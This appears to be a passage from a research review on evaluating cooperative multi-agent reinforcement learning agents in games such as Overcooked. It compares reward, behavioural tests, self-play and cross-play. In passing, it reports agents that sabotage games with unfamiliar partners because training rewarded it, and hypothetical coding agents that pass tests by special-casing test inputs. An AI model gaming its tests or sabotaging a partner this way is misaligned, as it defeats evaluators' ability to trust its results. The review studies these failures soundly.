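| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Coin Collector, separate networks | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

DisQ's largest saving came in Speaker Listener with separate networks, where the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. In two-agent Simple Spread, stricter thresholds on the size of the gap selected random starts with steadily lower average rewards.

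Adding DisQ to random testing raised the failure rate in 12 of 16 configurations, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of those. Adding it to the genetic algorithm raised the failure rate in only 8. So DisQ looks useful for filtering random starts, but much less dependable when added to a search that already targets low rewards.

### Where the gap gives no warning

Some failures have little to do with how the episode starts. In Knight Wizard Zombies, the agents' starting positions account for only 0.4% of the variance in reward, compared with 7.0% in two-agent Simple Spread. Depending on the type of training, 63% to 85% of failures in Knight Wizard Zombies involved no Q-value gap at any timestep.

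A check at the start of an episode also misses failures where the gap appears only during play. In two-agent Simple Spread teams with separate networks, about 22% of failures had a gap at the start, 60% developed one only during play and 18% never had one. Checking throughout the episode would catch more of these failures, but the evaluator would have to play the episodes, which checking only at the start avoids.

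DisQ also needs reasonably accurate Q-values. When Gross and colleagues stopped training a shared network after 10 million of its 100 million steps, random starts selected by DisQ had a failure rate of 2.7%, about half that of random testing. Many agents have no suitable Q-values. Knott and colleagues, for example, trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation, which learns probabilities for actions, so DisQ can't test them without modification.

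Agents can also make similar errors. In one Simple Spread episode that Gross and colleagues examined, both agents estimated a reward of about −40, but the episode ended at −83. Their estimates differed by 4.5, which was about a tenth of their shared error and just over the threshold of 3.79. DisQ therefore flagged the state, but would have discarded it if the estimates had been slightly closer.

### A low reward is still a reward

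DisQ selects episodes by disagreement but evaluates them by total reward. It therefore still measures the score, but in the worst few per cent of episodes. This is a self-play score, because the agents play with the teammates they trained with, so a team could pass every one of these tests and still perform badly with an unfamiliar teammate.

The threshold also makes it hard to compare agents. Because Gross and colleagues set it separately for each team, an excellent team and a poor one both fail about 5% of random episodes. That suits their aim of comparing testing methods, but the failure rate can't be used to judge whether teams with higher scores are more robust.

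In Speaker Listener, judging failure by low reward missed most of the behavioural failures of a team with a shared network. The listener finished nearest to a wrong landmark in 98.6% of the episodes that counted as failures, but also in 64.5% of those that did not. Since only about 5% of episodes counted as failures, more than nine in ten of the wrong-landmark episodes passed. A unit test that required the listener to finish nearest to the right landmark would have failed this team about two thirds of the time.

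Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a reward threshold can't distinguish poor coordination from one agent playing badly, but they found that visible coordination problems were more common in failed episodes. With separate networks, for example, Simple Spread agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of other episodes.

### Ambiguity, coverage and perfect results

Unit tests avoid relying on reward by checking for a particular response, which works only where one response is clearly right. Knott and colleagues found ambiguous situations fairly rare and discarded them. But a large part of cooperation is deciding who should fetch the onion and who should fetch the dish when either arrangement would work, and their suite tests little of this. They suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable responses. DisQ can include ambiguous situations because it uses a total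 and doesn't require a correct answer.

Coverage depends on the designer in both methods. A hand-written suite contains the situations its designers imagined or encountered while playing, and Knott and colleagues think others should keep adding to it. DisQ can try far more starting states, but only those its generator can produce, and the evaluator must decide what the generator may vary. Wang and Liu's program only adds objects to the kitchen, and Gross and colleagues vary only the starting state, so neither search is designed to test a partner who stops halfway through the game.

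Knott and colleagues stress that a perfect result does not prove that an agent is robust. Even in the tested situation, an agent that succeeds in 50 out of 50 independent rollouts could have a true failure rate of nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The agent may also have passed for the wrong reason. *Position* (2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that both pass every test for a bug fix, one by repairing the underlying fault and the other by writing special cases for the test inputs. Because Knott and colleagues have published their suite, a developer could similarly train an Overcooked agent on the test positions until it passes them all. That agent might still fail when the onion is on a different counter.

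## Training changes measured by both reward and behavioural tests

Knott and colleagues trained Overcooked agents in several ways and measured each agent's validation reward and its pass rate on the behavioural tests. They mainly wanted to know whether a designer would learn anything from the tests that the reward didn't already show. They predicted that a change in training would often improve one measure but not the other.

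They tried three kinds of change: starting training episodes from positions people had reached, replacing the behaviour cloning (BC) partner with the Theory of Mind (ToM) partner, and training with a population of partners instead of one.

### How the researchers trained the agents

The researchers hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play the four new layouts in pairs. After removing games where the players didn't seem engaged, they had 28 games each for Bottleneck and Center Objects and 31 each for Room and Center Pots. They split each layout's games into two groups with similar average rewards, one for the BC partners used in training and one for those used in validation.

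A BC population contained 20 partners trained on the same games, differing only in their random seeds. Training a separate partner for each human player would have given more variety, but no player had played enough games to train one. An agent that trained with a single BC partner trained with the best of the 20.

Each agent learned one layout with proximal policy optimisation, and training stopped once its reward had not improved for five million timesteps. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds, ran both evaluations on the agent from each seed, and mostly report averages over the four layouts.

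### How the ToM partner decides what to do

At every timestep, the ToM partner goes through roughly these steps:

1. It lists the open tasks in order of priority, such as delivering a finished soup or putting an onion in a pot.
2. It may cross off a task that the other cook seems to be doing already. It assumes this if the other cook is carrying a usable object, or has a useful one within a 180-degree field of view.
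3. It chooses a task. With a set probability it simply takes the most urgent one. Otherwise it works out the cheapest way for both cooks to complete the first few tasks on the list, looking between one and four tasks ahead, and does its own share.
4. It takes a step towards that task or pauses.

Further settings control how it moves. It may plan a route around the other cook or ignore them, and when the two bump into each other it steps aside with a set probability. It sometimes stops to "think" after finishing part of a task. It also makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the standard form of this rule, the probability of taking action $a$ is

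$$P(a)\propto e^{-\beta c(a)}$$

where $c(a)$ is the length of the shortest route that begins with that action, and $\beta$ is a "rationality coefficient". At $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely. At $\beta=1$, the lowest value in the hand-set populations, an action that makes the route one timestep longer is about 37% as likely as the best action. At 20, the highest value, the partner almost never takes it.

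Knott and colleagues fitted these settings to the recorded human games and used the best fit whenever an agent trained with a single ToM partner. For populations, the fitted settings were too similar, so they chose more varied ones by hand, then played several games with the resulting partners to check that the partners still seemed human. They also made a population with random settings.

Each kind of partner has drawbacks. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, point out that models trained only on human data tend to play worse than people. An agent that trains with such a model also has an incentive to exploit its flaws, which takes the pair into situations that the human data doesn't cover. A hand-designed planner needs less data, but building the right assumptions into it takes a lot of engineering.

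### Similar rewards, different behaviour

The fitted ToM partner and the best BC partner differed by only 5.9 points in validation reward but by 60 percentage points in state robustness.

If failures of the kind these tests check for caused the whole difference in reward, and each failure lost the team one soup, the tested situations would have to come up only about once every two episodes. A 60-point difference in pass rate could therefore easily produce a small difference in reward.

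Knott and colleagues paired every BC partner with all the others and chose the one with the highest average reward. It still failed about four in five state tests, so an agent chosen this way may not be robust.

However, the ToM partner is ahead on both measures. A designer who knew only the rewards would have ranked the two players correctly but not known how much they differed. Also, neither player learned by reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of changing an agent's training.

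### The training changes side by side

For the trained agents, Knott and colleagues mostly describe their results by direction. On average over the four layouts, the main changes had these effects:

| Training change | Validation reward | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse starts, with BC partners | Level | Mostly up |
| Diverse starts, with ToM partners | Down | Mostly up |
| 20 BC partners instead of one | Up | Up |
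| 20 ToM partners instead of one | Level or down | Level or down |
| One ToM partner instead of one BC partner | Nearly level | State robustness up without diverse starts, otherwise level or down |
| 10 BC and 10 ToM partners instead of 20 BC | Up | About level |

None of these changes produced a robust agent, since no trained agent scored above 65%.

### Starting in the middle of a game

In ordinary training, every episode starts from the same position. With diverse starts, each episode starts from a position in a recorded human game, perhaps with a half-filled pot and a plate on the counter. The agent has to deal with positions it might never reach by its own play.

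The researchers weren't sure this would work, because two people playing together may reach different positions from a person playing with an agent. If so, the agent would be practising from positions unlike those it would meet when playing with a person.

Training from diverse starting states raised the pass rate in all but one combination of test category and partner type. But validation reward stayed about the same with behaviour-cloned (BC) partners and fell with theory-of-mind (ToM) partners. Knott and colleagues compare this to image classification, where making a model more robust to deliberately misleading images can reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones.

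A plausible explanation is that diverse starts give unusual positions more weight in training but not in the validation reward. An agent of limited capacity that learns to handle more positions may then play the common ones slightly worse. If so, the agent gives up some reward to become more robust, though a larger network or longer training might reduce the loss.

Knott and colleagues describe the same result differently in an extended abstract published for a conference in the same year. In the abstract, reward stays level for agents trained with one partner and falls for agents trained with 20, regardless of partner type. The two descriptions agree about agents trained with one BC partner (level) and with 20 ToM partners (down), but conflict about agents trained with one ToM partner and with 20 BC partners. Both report improved state robustness, but the full paper also reports improved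 agent robustness, while the abstract reports improved agent robustness with memory.

Both versions report that diverse starts raised state robustness and did not raise reward, so this finding seems reliable. The claim that reward fell is less certain because it depends on the choice of agents.

The Center Pots layout was an exception. There, agents trained with a ToM partner did worse on the agent robustness tests when they trained from diverse starts. Practice in unusual positions doesn't necessarily help an agent deal with unusual partners.

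Gessler and colleagues played with the Overcooked agents that Carroll's team had released and found that plates on several counters were enough to stall them, even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout.

### More partners

Training with a population of 20 BC partners instead of one improved both reward and results in all three categories of test. This is the strongest support for using reward as a guide to robustness.

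With ToM partners, a population had no effect or made things worse on both measures. Knott and colleagues were "not sure what to make of" this reversal. They tentatively suggest that the ToM partners differed too much for the agent to learn to play with them all, and that a larger network and more training time might help.

To look into this, they trained 20 further agents in Counter Circuit, each with one of the 20 hand-set ToM partners. The results varied widely, so some of these partners were much better to learn from than others. This partly supports their explanation, but it also suggests a simpler one. The single ToM partner in the main experiment had the settings that best fitted human play, while the population had settings chosen for variety. Moving from one partner to 20 therefore changed the quality of the partners as well as their number.

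When the researchers enlarged the ToM population in steps up to 500 partners, every measure slowly improved. This also fits badly with the idea of too much diversity, since a population of 500 is presumably no less diverse than one of 20. Perhaps a larger population includes partners that fall between very different ones, so what the agent learns from one partner is more useful with another.

Later work supports the suggestion that diverse training needs a more capable learner. Zhang's team report that Jha's team tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, but standard models didn't perform well. Zhang's team made the combination work by also training the agent to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered the cross-play score.

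In games with 73 people, Zhang and colleagues' agent earned more reward than agents trained by five other methods, and the players rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Knott and colleagues had suggested varied layouts as a likely way to improve state robustness. But Zhang and colleagues judged their agents by reward and ratings, so it is still unknown whether these agents would pass more behavioural tests.

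### A more robust partner

A ToM partner copes with most odd positions, so one might expect an agent trained with it to become much more robust than an agent trained with a BC partner. Knott and colleagues predicted an improvement in state robustness.

Training with a ToM partner improved an agent's results on the state tests, but only without diverse starts. With diverse starts, agents trained with and without the ToM partner did about equally well. The researchers suspect that agents already learn from diverse starts whatever the ToM partner teaches.

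On every other measure, the ToM-trained agent was about the same or worse. The validation rewards were nearly identical, so a designer who looked only at them would have concluded that the choice of partner made no difference. Knott and colleagues think that the ToM partner increased the number of positions the agent could handle but made it slightly worse at ordinary play, and that these two effects cancelled out in the reward.

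This interpretation is reasonable, but the results differ between layouts in ways the averages don't show. With diverse starts, the ToM-trained agent was somewhat more robust to unusual states in Center Objects and Room, and less robust in Bottleneck. The choice of partner may therefore matter in each layout even where the average suggests that it doesn't.

### A validation set that resembled the training set

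Training with a mixed population of 10 BC and 10 ToM partners is the main example of reward rising without robustness. It gave a significantly higher validation reward than training with 20 BC partners, but about the same test results. Agent robustness was slightly better and agent robustness with memory slightly worse, and the researchers could see no clear reason for either difference.

The choice of validation partners may explain the higher reward. Half were BC partners and half were ToM partners, the same mixture the agent had trained with. An agent trained only with BC partners had not met ToM partners before validation. If training with the mixture earns an agent 20 more points with ToM partners and no more with BC partners, its average validation reward rises by 10, even if it does no better with any other partners.

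The mixed population's gain in reward also came entirely from one of the four layouts, Bottleneck. This is weak support for a general claim about mixed populations.

The BC half of the validation set is also limited. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares people's paths through three of the original layouts with those of BC models. The models did not cover everything that people did, and the paper concludes that scores with such models can't fully compare training methods. The mixed population's results are therefore as much a reason to doubt this set of validation partners as to doubt reward in general. With more varied partners, the apparent gain might have been smaller, and reward and the behavioural tests might have agreed.

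### How uncorrelated is "relatively uncorrelated"?

Knott and colleagues call the information from the tests "relatively uncorrelated" with average reward, but they don't report a correlation coefficient. Most of their evidence is about whether average reward and test results change in the same direction after a change in training. The two can change in different directions even if they are strongly correlated across agents.

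The measures sometimes moved together, as when the researchers changed the size of the BC or ToM population. They also moved together in Bottleneck when the researchers compared hand-chosen and random settings for a ToM population. The hand-chosen settings did much better there on both validation reward and agent robustness with memory, although random settings were better on average over the four layouts.

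The 20 agents trained in Counter Circuit would be the most suitable for calculating a correlation, because they differed only in their training partner. The researchers say that these agents' reward and test results often differed substantially. But all 20 played in a single layout, and with so few agents even a correlation of 0.4 would not be statistically distinguishable from zero, so a moderate relationship is hard to rule out by looking at a chart.

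The researchers' main claim is that the tests can provide information that validation reward doesn't, which is more modest than their poster's slogan, "Reward ≠ Robustness". They call their conclusions about particular training methods more preliminary. The effect of diverse starts on state robustness is enough to support the main claim, which needs only one solid example. To show that reward is generally a poor predictor of robustness, they would have needed many more agents, layouts and kinds of validation partner.

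### A second set of kitchens

Few researchers seem to have reused the test suite. The most useful exception is a University of Stuttgart master's thesis, *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023), which adapted the tests to two other layouts, Asymmetric Advantages and Many Orders. Many Orders is a tight kitchen with onions, tomatoes and several possible recipes. The resulting suite has 15 tests in 112 variants.

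Ruhdorfer wanted to know whether agents cooperate better if they also learn to predict things about their partner. His agents predicted the partner's next goal, its next action or the activity inside its network. He added these prediction tasks to three training methods:

- ordinary self-play;
- maximum entropy population training (MEP), which rewards the training partners for being different from each other;
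- hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which uses partners with strong preferences of their own, such as liking or avoiding certain objects.

For each method he compared an agent without predictions and agents with three combinations of predictions, which makes 12 agents per layout. He ran the tests on all of them and measured their reward with 20 versions of Knott and colleagues' ToM partner. He doesn't calculate a correlation between the two measures, but his published averages are enough to do so. With equal weight on the three test categories, they give:

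| Layout | All 12 agents | The 8 agents trained with a population |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.96 | −0.09 |
| Many Orders | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In Asymmetric Advantages, the high correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between two groups of agents. The four self-play agents earned between 143 and 210 points and passed 23% to 32% of the tests, while the eight agents trained with a population earned between 258 and 277 and passed 61% to 69%. Reward clearly separates the two groups but does not predict which of the eight population-trained agents is most robust.

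In Many Orders, the eight agents' rewards ranged from 15 to 333. Some could barely play with the ToM partner, so reward still separated competent agents from incompetent ones.

These coefficients are imprecise. With eight agents, the 95% interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.75 to 0.66. The two measures also overlap, because a greedy version of the ToM partner acts as the other cook in many of the tests, and this could make the measures agree more than they would with a different partner. In Many Orders, an agent that acted at random passed 53% of the agent robustness tests, so that category is of little use for judging the weaker agents there.

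### When predictions raise the score

Ruhdorfer's experiment also shows what happens when someone changes the training of an agent that is already fairly good. Adding predictions to the MEP agent in Asymmetric Advantages had these effects:

| Predictions added | Reward with ToM partners | State robustness | Agent robustness | Agent robustness with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 257.6 | 52.0% | 81.2% | 67.4% |
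| Goal | 270.8 | 54.1% | 67.5% | 81.9% |
| Goal and action | 273.8 | 60.8% | 65.0% | 82.4% |
| Goal, action and network activity | 273.4 | 48.1% | 62.5% | 76.9% |

All three versions earned more reward and did better on the tests that require memory, but did worse on the other tests of agent robustness. Whether reward and robustness rise together can therefore depend on the kind of robustness tested. Results varied a good deal between training runs, so the size of each change is uncertain, but its direction was the same in all three versions.

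Ruhdorfer concludes that good performance and good test results "might not necessarily be linked". He notes that his prediction tasks affected test results less than simply varying the starting positions did in Knott and colleagues' work. His figures suggest, more narrowly, that the link is strong when poor agents are compared with competent ones but may disappear among competent agents.

He also found that results depend heavily on luck in training. His best agent in Many Orders was an HSP agent that the method's inventors had released. When he trained another HSP agent with a new population of partners, it scored a reward of 116 with the ToM partner, compared with 333 for the released agent. Its pass rates were also lower, at 38% rather than 53% for state robustness and 64% rather than 74% for agent robustness with memory. The drop in reward was proportionally much larger. Retraining only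 the agent, with new seeds but the same partners, would not reveal this kind of variation.

Reward and behavioural tests disagree most when reward is measured in self-play. In Many Orders, adding all three predictions to a self-play agent raised its self-play score from 105.5 to 129.6. Its pass rate on the tests that require memory fell from 39.9% to zero, and its state robustness fell from 10.8% to 7.4%. Its average reward with the ToM partner also fell, from 171.8 to 76.6, although the runs varied widely. A designer who relied on the self-play score would have thought the agent had improved, though measuring reward with an outside partner would have given some warning.

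## Failure in unfamiliar states

An agent's self-play score can rise while it gets worse at playing with anyone else, because the agent and its copy tend to repeat one rewarding routine and visit only a small part of the game. In states that rarely come up during training, the network still produces an action, but few updates have improved that action.

A partner can put an agent in an unfamiliar state without making a mistake, for instance by walking the other way round a counter or putting an onion down one tile further along. If the agent's response doesn't change the kitchen, the agent faces the same state again and may repeat the response until the episode ends. A harmless detour at timestep 100 of 400 could then reduce the reward by three quarters. When Gessler and colleagues stalled agents with stray plates, some stood still in a corner, and others kept putting an onion on a counter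 and picking it up again.

Jha and colleagues mapped where self-play agents went in Counter Circuit. One agent had learned to walk clockwise, with the cook at the top doing more of the work, while another walked anticlockwise, with the cook at the bottom doing more. Both routines were excellent, but the agents struggled when paired with each other.

The walking direction is a convention, like the choice of lever in Hu and colleagues' game. But the lever players choose at the same moment and can't correct a mismatch, whereas a cook who meets its partner coming the other way could turn round, provided it has learned to act from that position. Gessler and colleagues argue that when both players can see the whole state, each can work out a good joint plan afresh at every timestep, so the pair fails only if their plans clash immediately. They therefore separate three causes of a self-play gap: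 poor training, lack of practice in unfamiliar states, and incompatible conventions.

### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game to have a self-play gap without any need for a convention. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Bob can't see the animal or the button, but he sees which of $2N$ light bulbs comes on, and he has to say which animal Alice saw. The team earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

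If Alice presses button $a$, the bulb that lights up is number

$$2a+b$$

where $b$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. An even number always means a cat and an odd number always means a dog, whichever button Alice presses. Bob can therefore play perfectly with any Alice.

Suppose there are ten buttons and Alice always presses button 3. Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7, and learns that 6 means a cat and 7 means a dog, so the pair gets a perfect score. If Bob is then paired with a different Alice who always presses button 8, he sees bulbs 16 and 17 and hasn't learned what they mean. If he guesses, the team averages zero.

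The researchers trained ten pairs of agents in self-play. The pairs succeeded together but failed when they swapped partners. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random earned a perfect score with every Alice.

A Bob who has memorised two bulbs and a Bob who has learned the rule both score 10 in self-play. Measuring that score more precisely would not distinguish them, because the other bulbs never light up during evaluation.

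A random Alice is an ideal training partner here because every button is equally good. But in Overcooked, a cook who acts at random will rarely reach the states a competent stranger would produce. Knott and colleagues similarly expect a population of random partners to be of little use unless it is extremely large.

### Starting from other agents' games

To find out how much of the self-play gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per layout in ordinary self-play and ten more with a method they call state augmentation. It works as follows:

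1. Pair the agents with each other, play some episodes and store every tenth state.
2. Train each agent in self-play, starting every episode from a randomly chosen stored state.
3. Empty the store and repeat, for ten rounds in total, so that the stored states keep up with the agents' changing behaviour.

Each group trained for 10 million timesteps in total. Agents from different runs played together only to supply states and never learned from each other's actions, so any improvement with unfamiliar partners didn't come from practising with them.

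*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a similar, earlier step called "mixed-play", in which an episode begins with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play actions, then continues in self-play from the resulting state. This was meant to stop agents from recognising an unfamiliar partner and sabotaging the game, a behaviour that some methods for training diverse agents accidentally reward.

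State augmentation had these effects on average scores:

| Layout | Ordinary self-play score | Ordinary cross-play score | Augmented self-play score | Augmented cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

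In the last three layouts, some pairs of ordinary agents played as well as in self-play, while others failed almost completely. After state augmentation, no pair failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from poor state coverage, and that the original Overcooked is therefore not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to less than 10. In Coordination Ring it fell only from 118 to 71, partly because the self-play score also rose by 55 points. Cross-play scores rose from 45% to 93% of what ordinary agents earned in self-play in Coordination Ring, and from 36% to 86% in Counter Circuit. The gap alone can therefore understate an improvement.

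The cross-play scores may overestimate how well the agents would do with a partner from outside the group, because the agents trained from states that arose in games with the same nine partners they later met. They had never trained with those partners, but they had practised in the situations those partners create. Starting all ten agents from a common store of states may also have made them more alike. This does little to weaken the evidence that unfamiliar states cause failures.

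### When the self-play score was a good guide

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary agents' scores with unfamiliar partners were within 2 points of their scores with copies of themselves, so self-play scores closely predicted cross-play scores. Gessler and colleagues think that these layouts have few high-scoring strategies, so independently trained agents play in similar ways and rarely encounter unfamiliar behavior from each other.

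In Forced Coordination, the ten ordinary agents' self-play scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, while their cross-play scores had a standard deviation of 70. The self-play scores varied too little for a designer to use them to predict which agents would cooperate well with strangers.

The self-play score was also an inconsistent indicator of whether state augmentation had worked. It rose in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so a designer relying on it would have kept the method in both. In Forced Coordination, self-play rose by 1 point while cross-play rose by 55, so the designer might well have dropped the method.

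Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also trained ten self-play agents per layout, but self-play and cross-play scores matched closely in only one of the two easy layouts. In Asymmetric Advantages, their agents scored 500 in self-play and 499 in cross-play. In Cramped Room, the scores were 253 and 187, a gap of 66 points instead of 2.

Differences in training might explain this. Kang and colleagues trained their agents for three times as long and used a recurrent network. They also gave a smaller bonus for varied actions, which may have let the agents settle into narrower routines. Whatever the reason, a small gap in one study doesn't guarantee a small gap in another study of the same layout.

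A good cross-play score doesn't guarantee state robustness either. Stray plates stalled the agents from Carroll's team even in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between their own agents' self-play and cross-play scores. Like self-play, cross-play can miss this weakness because no agent has to cope with clutter if none of them leaves any.

### Why did diverse starts not raise reward in 2021?

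State augmentation resembles the diverse starts that Knott and colleagues had tried, which improved behavioural test results but left validation reward level or lower. It is odd that starting episodes from varied states should raise the score so much in one study and not at all in the other. The experiments differ in almost every other respect, however:

| | Knott and colleagues | Gessler and colleagues |
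|---|---|---|
| Source of starting states | Recorded games between people | Games between the agents in training, renewed every round |
| Training partner | One simulated human or a population of them | A copy of the agent |
| Network | Recurrent | No memory |
| Layouts | Four new ones | The original five |
| Partners in the evaluation | 20 held-out simulated humans | Agents from other runs of the same method |

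The source of the states probably matters a lot. The states taken from games between people may have been the wrong ones, as Knott and colleagues feared. State augmentation largely avoids this problem because its starting states come from the same pairings used in the evaluation.

How much agents can gain from practice in unfamiliar states depends on their partners. A self-play agent has trained only with a copy of itself, so it often fails with a new partner, and this practice can prevent those failures. In Counter Circuit, ordinary agents lost 104 points when they changed partners. The agents in the earlier study had trained with simulated humans and were evaluated with simulated humans of the same types. They probably encountered fewer unfamiliar states, so extra practice could recover less reward, while any harm it did to ordinary play would still lower the score.

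That account fits the cross-play results but not the rise in self-play scores. An agent that plays with a copy of itself from the usual starting position doesn't need to recover from a stranger's behaviour, so extra practice in unusual states should have helped little. But in Coordination Ring, some augmented agents found more efficient strategies and scored around 300. Starting in the middle of someone else's game may have exposed these agents to high-scoring situations they would not have found by themselves, such as two pots in use at once. However, recorded human games should contain such situations too, and diverse starts did not raise reward.

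Settling this would take further experiments that change one factor at a time. The most useful would be to train self-play agents from recorded human states and measure their cross-play scores, or to give the augmented agents the 2021 behavioural tests. Gessler and colleagues measured only reward, so their results don't show whether an augmented agent would pick up a stray dish or take over from a motionless partner. State augmentation improved cross-play much less in their newer layouts, where one cook has information that the other lacks.

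### Varying the whole kitchen

State augmentation varies what happens in a kitchen but keeps the kitchen the same. Jha and colleagues vary the kitchen itself in their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). A CEC agent trains only with a copy of itself, but in a new kitchen each time. In the notation used earlier, with $m$ for the kitchen, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[S(\pi,\pi;m)\right]$$

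Fictitious co-play does the opposite, keeping $m$ fixed and averaging over partners.

Jha and colleagues first tried the idea in a game called Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides of a five-by-five grid with two green squares, each the same distance from both players. The team loses 1 point every timestep but gains 3 whenever the players stand on different green squares. A self-play pair can learn that red goes up and blue goes down, but this fails when red is paired with a blue player that also goes up.

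CEC changes the positions of the players and the squares in every training episode, so the rule "go up" no longer works. Agents from separate runs then played together on the original arrangement, which had been left out of training. The best possible score is 191 out of 200, or 0.955, because the players need three steps to reach the squares before earning a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97. CEC agents averaged 0.931.

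In a harder version with two pairs of target squares, all methods did worse but ranked in the same order. On the arrangement that the other methods had trained on, CEC scored 0.404, fictitious co-play 0.251 and ordinary self-play 0.083. On new arrangements, CEC scored 0.446, while the other two scored 0.005 or less.

A generator makes each Overcooked kitchen by keeping only the walls of one of the five original layouts and placing new onion and dish piles, pots and serving areas where a cook can reach them. It then adds a second set, positions the cooks and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. The researchers excluded the five original arrangements from training, but CEC agents had still trained in kitchens with the same walls as the test layouts and objects in other places. This makes the test somewhat easier than one in a completely new kitchen.

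### Specialists and generalists

Jha and colleagues compared CEC with three methods that trained a separate agent for each original layout: ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play, and Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T). E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions. The researchers trained every agent for 3 billion timesteps and repeated each method with six random seeds.

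CEC had the highest average cross-play score of the four methods on the original layouts, about 131 points, although it was the only one that hadn't trained on them. The researchers also paired agents trained by different methods, to check that the CEC agents hadn't just learned the same habits as each other. CEC agents worked about as well with these partners as the population-trained agents did.

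The contrast was much larger in 100 new kitchens from the generator. Fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero in all of them, even though the tasks and tools were the same. The researchers think these agents had learned sequences of movements, such as going to the third tile from the left and pressing the button, rather than how to make soup. Zhang and colleagues later found that five methods trained on single layouts also failed in 100 new kitchens.

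Further training in one kitchen also made agents worse in new ones. Jha and colleagues trained copies of a CEC agent for another 100 million timesteps, each on one of the original layouts. The copies improved in cross-play on those layouts but averaged only 42 points in the 100 new kitchens, significantly less than the agent they came from. An agent that combined CEC with E3T's unpredictable partner averaged only 28 points on the original layouts but 58 in the new kitchens. A ranking based on the original layouts would have placed the copies above this agent, which is the wrong order for anyone who planned to use them in new kitchens.

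The researchers also recruited 80 people, half to play in the Counter Circuit kitchen and half in Coordination Ring. E3T, which had trained in these kitchens, earned more reward than CEC, which had trained in neither. CEC still earned significantly more than fictitious co-play. When self-play and co-play agents played in a kitchen they hadn't trained in, they couldn't cooperate, and people rated them the most frustrating partners.

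People preferred CEC to E3T even though they earned less reward with it. They rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC steps aside and adapts to its partner, which lowers the reward if the person plays badly. People answered seven rating questions, but their answers were closely correlated, so they are closer to one strong preference than to seven separate findings.

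E3T was the best agent in the study when it played with people in the kitchens it was trained in, but it never scored a point in the 100 new kitchens. Its reward in a training kitchen was a reasonable guide to its reward with new people in that kitchen, but not to its reward in a different kitchen.

CEC's training suggests that self-play scores are more useful when averaged over many kitchens. As the agents' average self-play reward across generated kitchens rose, their cross-play scores also rose on all five original layouts, though at different speeds. This is modest evidence, because almost any measure of skill rises during successful training. But an average over thousands of kitchens covers far more states than a score from one, and it should be harder to raise with a routine that works in only one kitchen.

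However, training in varied environments doesn't always produce agents that can cooperate with new partners. In a foraging game where two players must go to the same place, Zhang and colleagues found that CEC agents coped with new locations but did worse with new partners.

### A second comparison

Kang and colleagues ran CEC, ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play again with ten seeds each. They also introduced State-Blocked Coordination, in which an agent trains half the time with its copy and half the time with a partner that loses reward for going near a chosen state. That partner has to find another way of doing the job, so the agent sees states that ordinary self-play would miss. In each cell below, the self-play score comes first and the cross-play score second:

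| Layout | Ordinary self-play | CEC | Fictitious co-play | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 82 / 52 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 203 / 175 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 221 / 219 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 112 / 81 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 / 499 | 283 / 251 | 498 / 479 | 500 / 493 |

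Ordinary self-play had a higher self-play score than CEC in all five layouts, but CEC had the higher cross-play score in four of them. In Asymmetric Advantages, where playing with an unfamiliar partner causes almost no trouble, ordinary self-play won on both scores by more than 200 points. Training across many kitchens doesn't seem worthwhile for a kitchen where an agent trained only there already works well with every partner.

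These results conflict with those of Jha and colleagues on the value of varied partners. Fictitious co-play had a higher cross-play score than CEC in every layout except Coordination Ring, where CEC led by 9 points. Kang and colleagues gave CEC 3 billion timesteps of training across all its kitchens and most other methods 30 million per layout, whereas every method in the earlier study had 3 billion. Perhaps fictitious co-play gets worse with very long training in one kitchen, or perhaps the two teams' versions of it differ in some important way. Current evidence does not establish that varied kitchens prepare an agent for new partners better than varied partners do.

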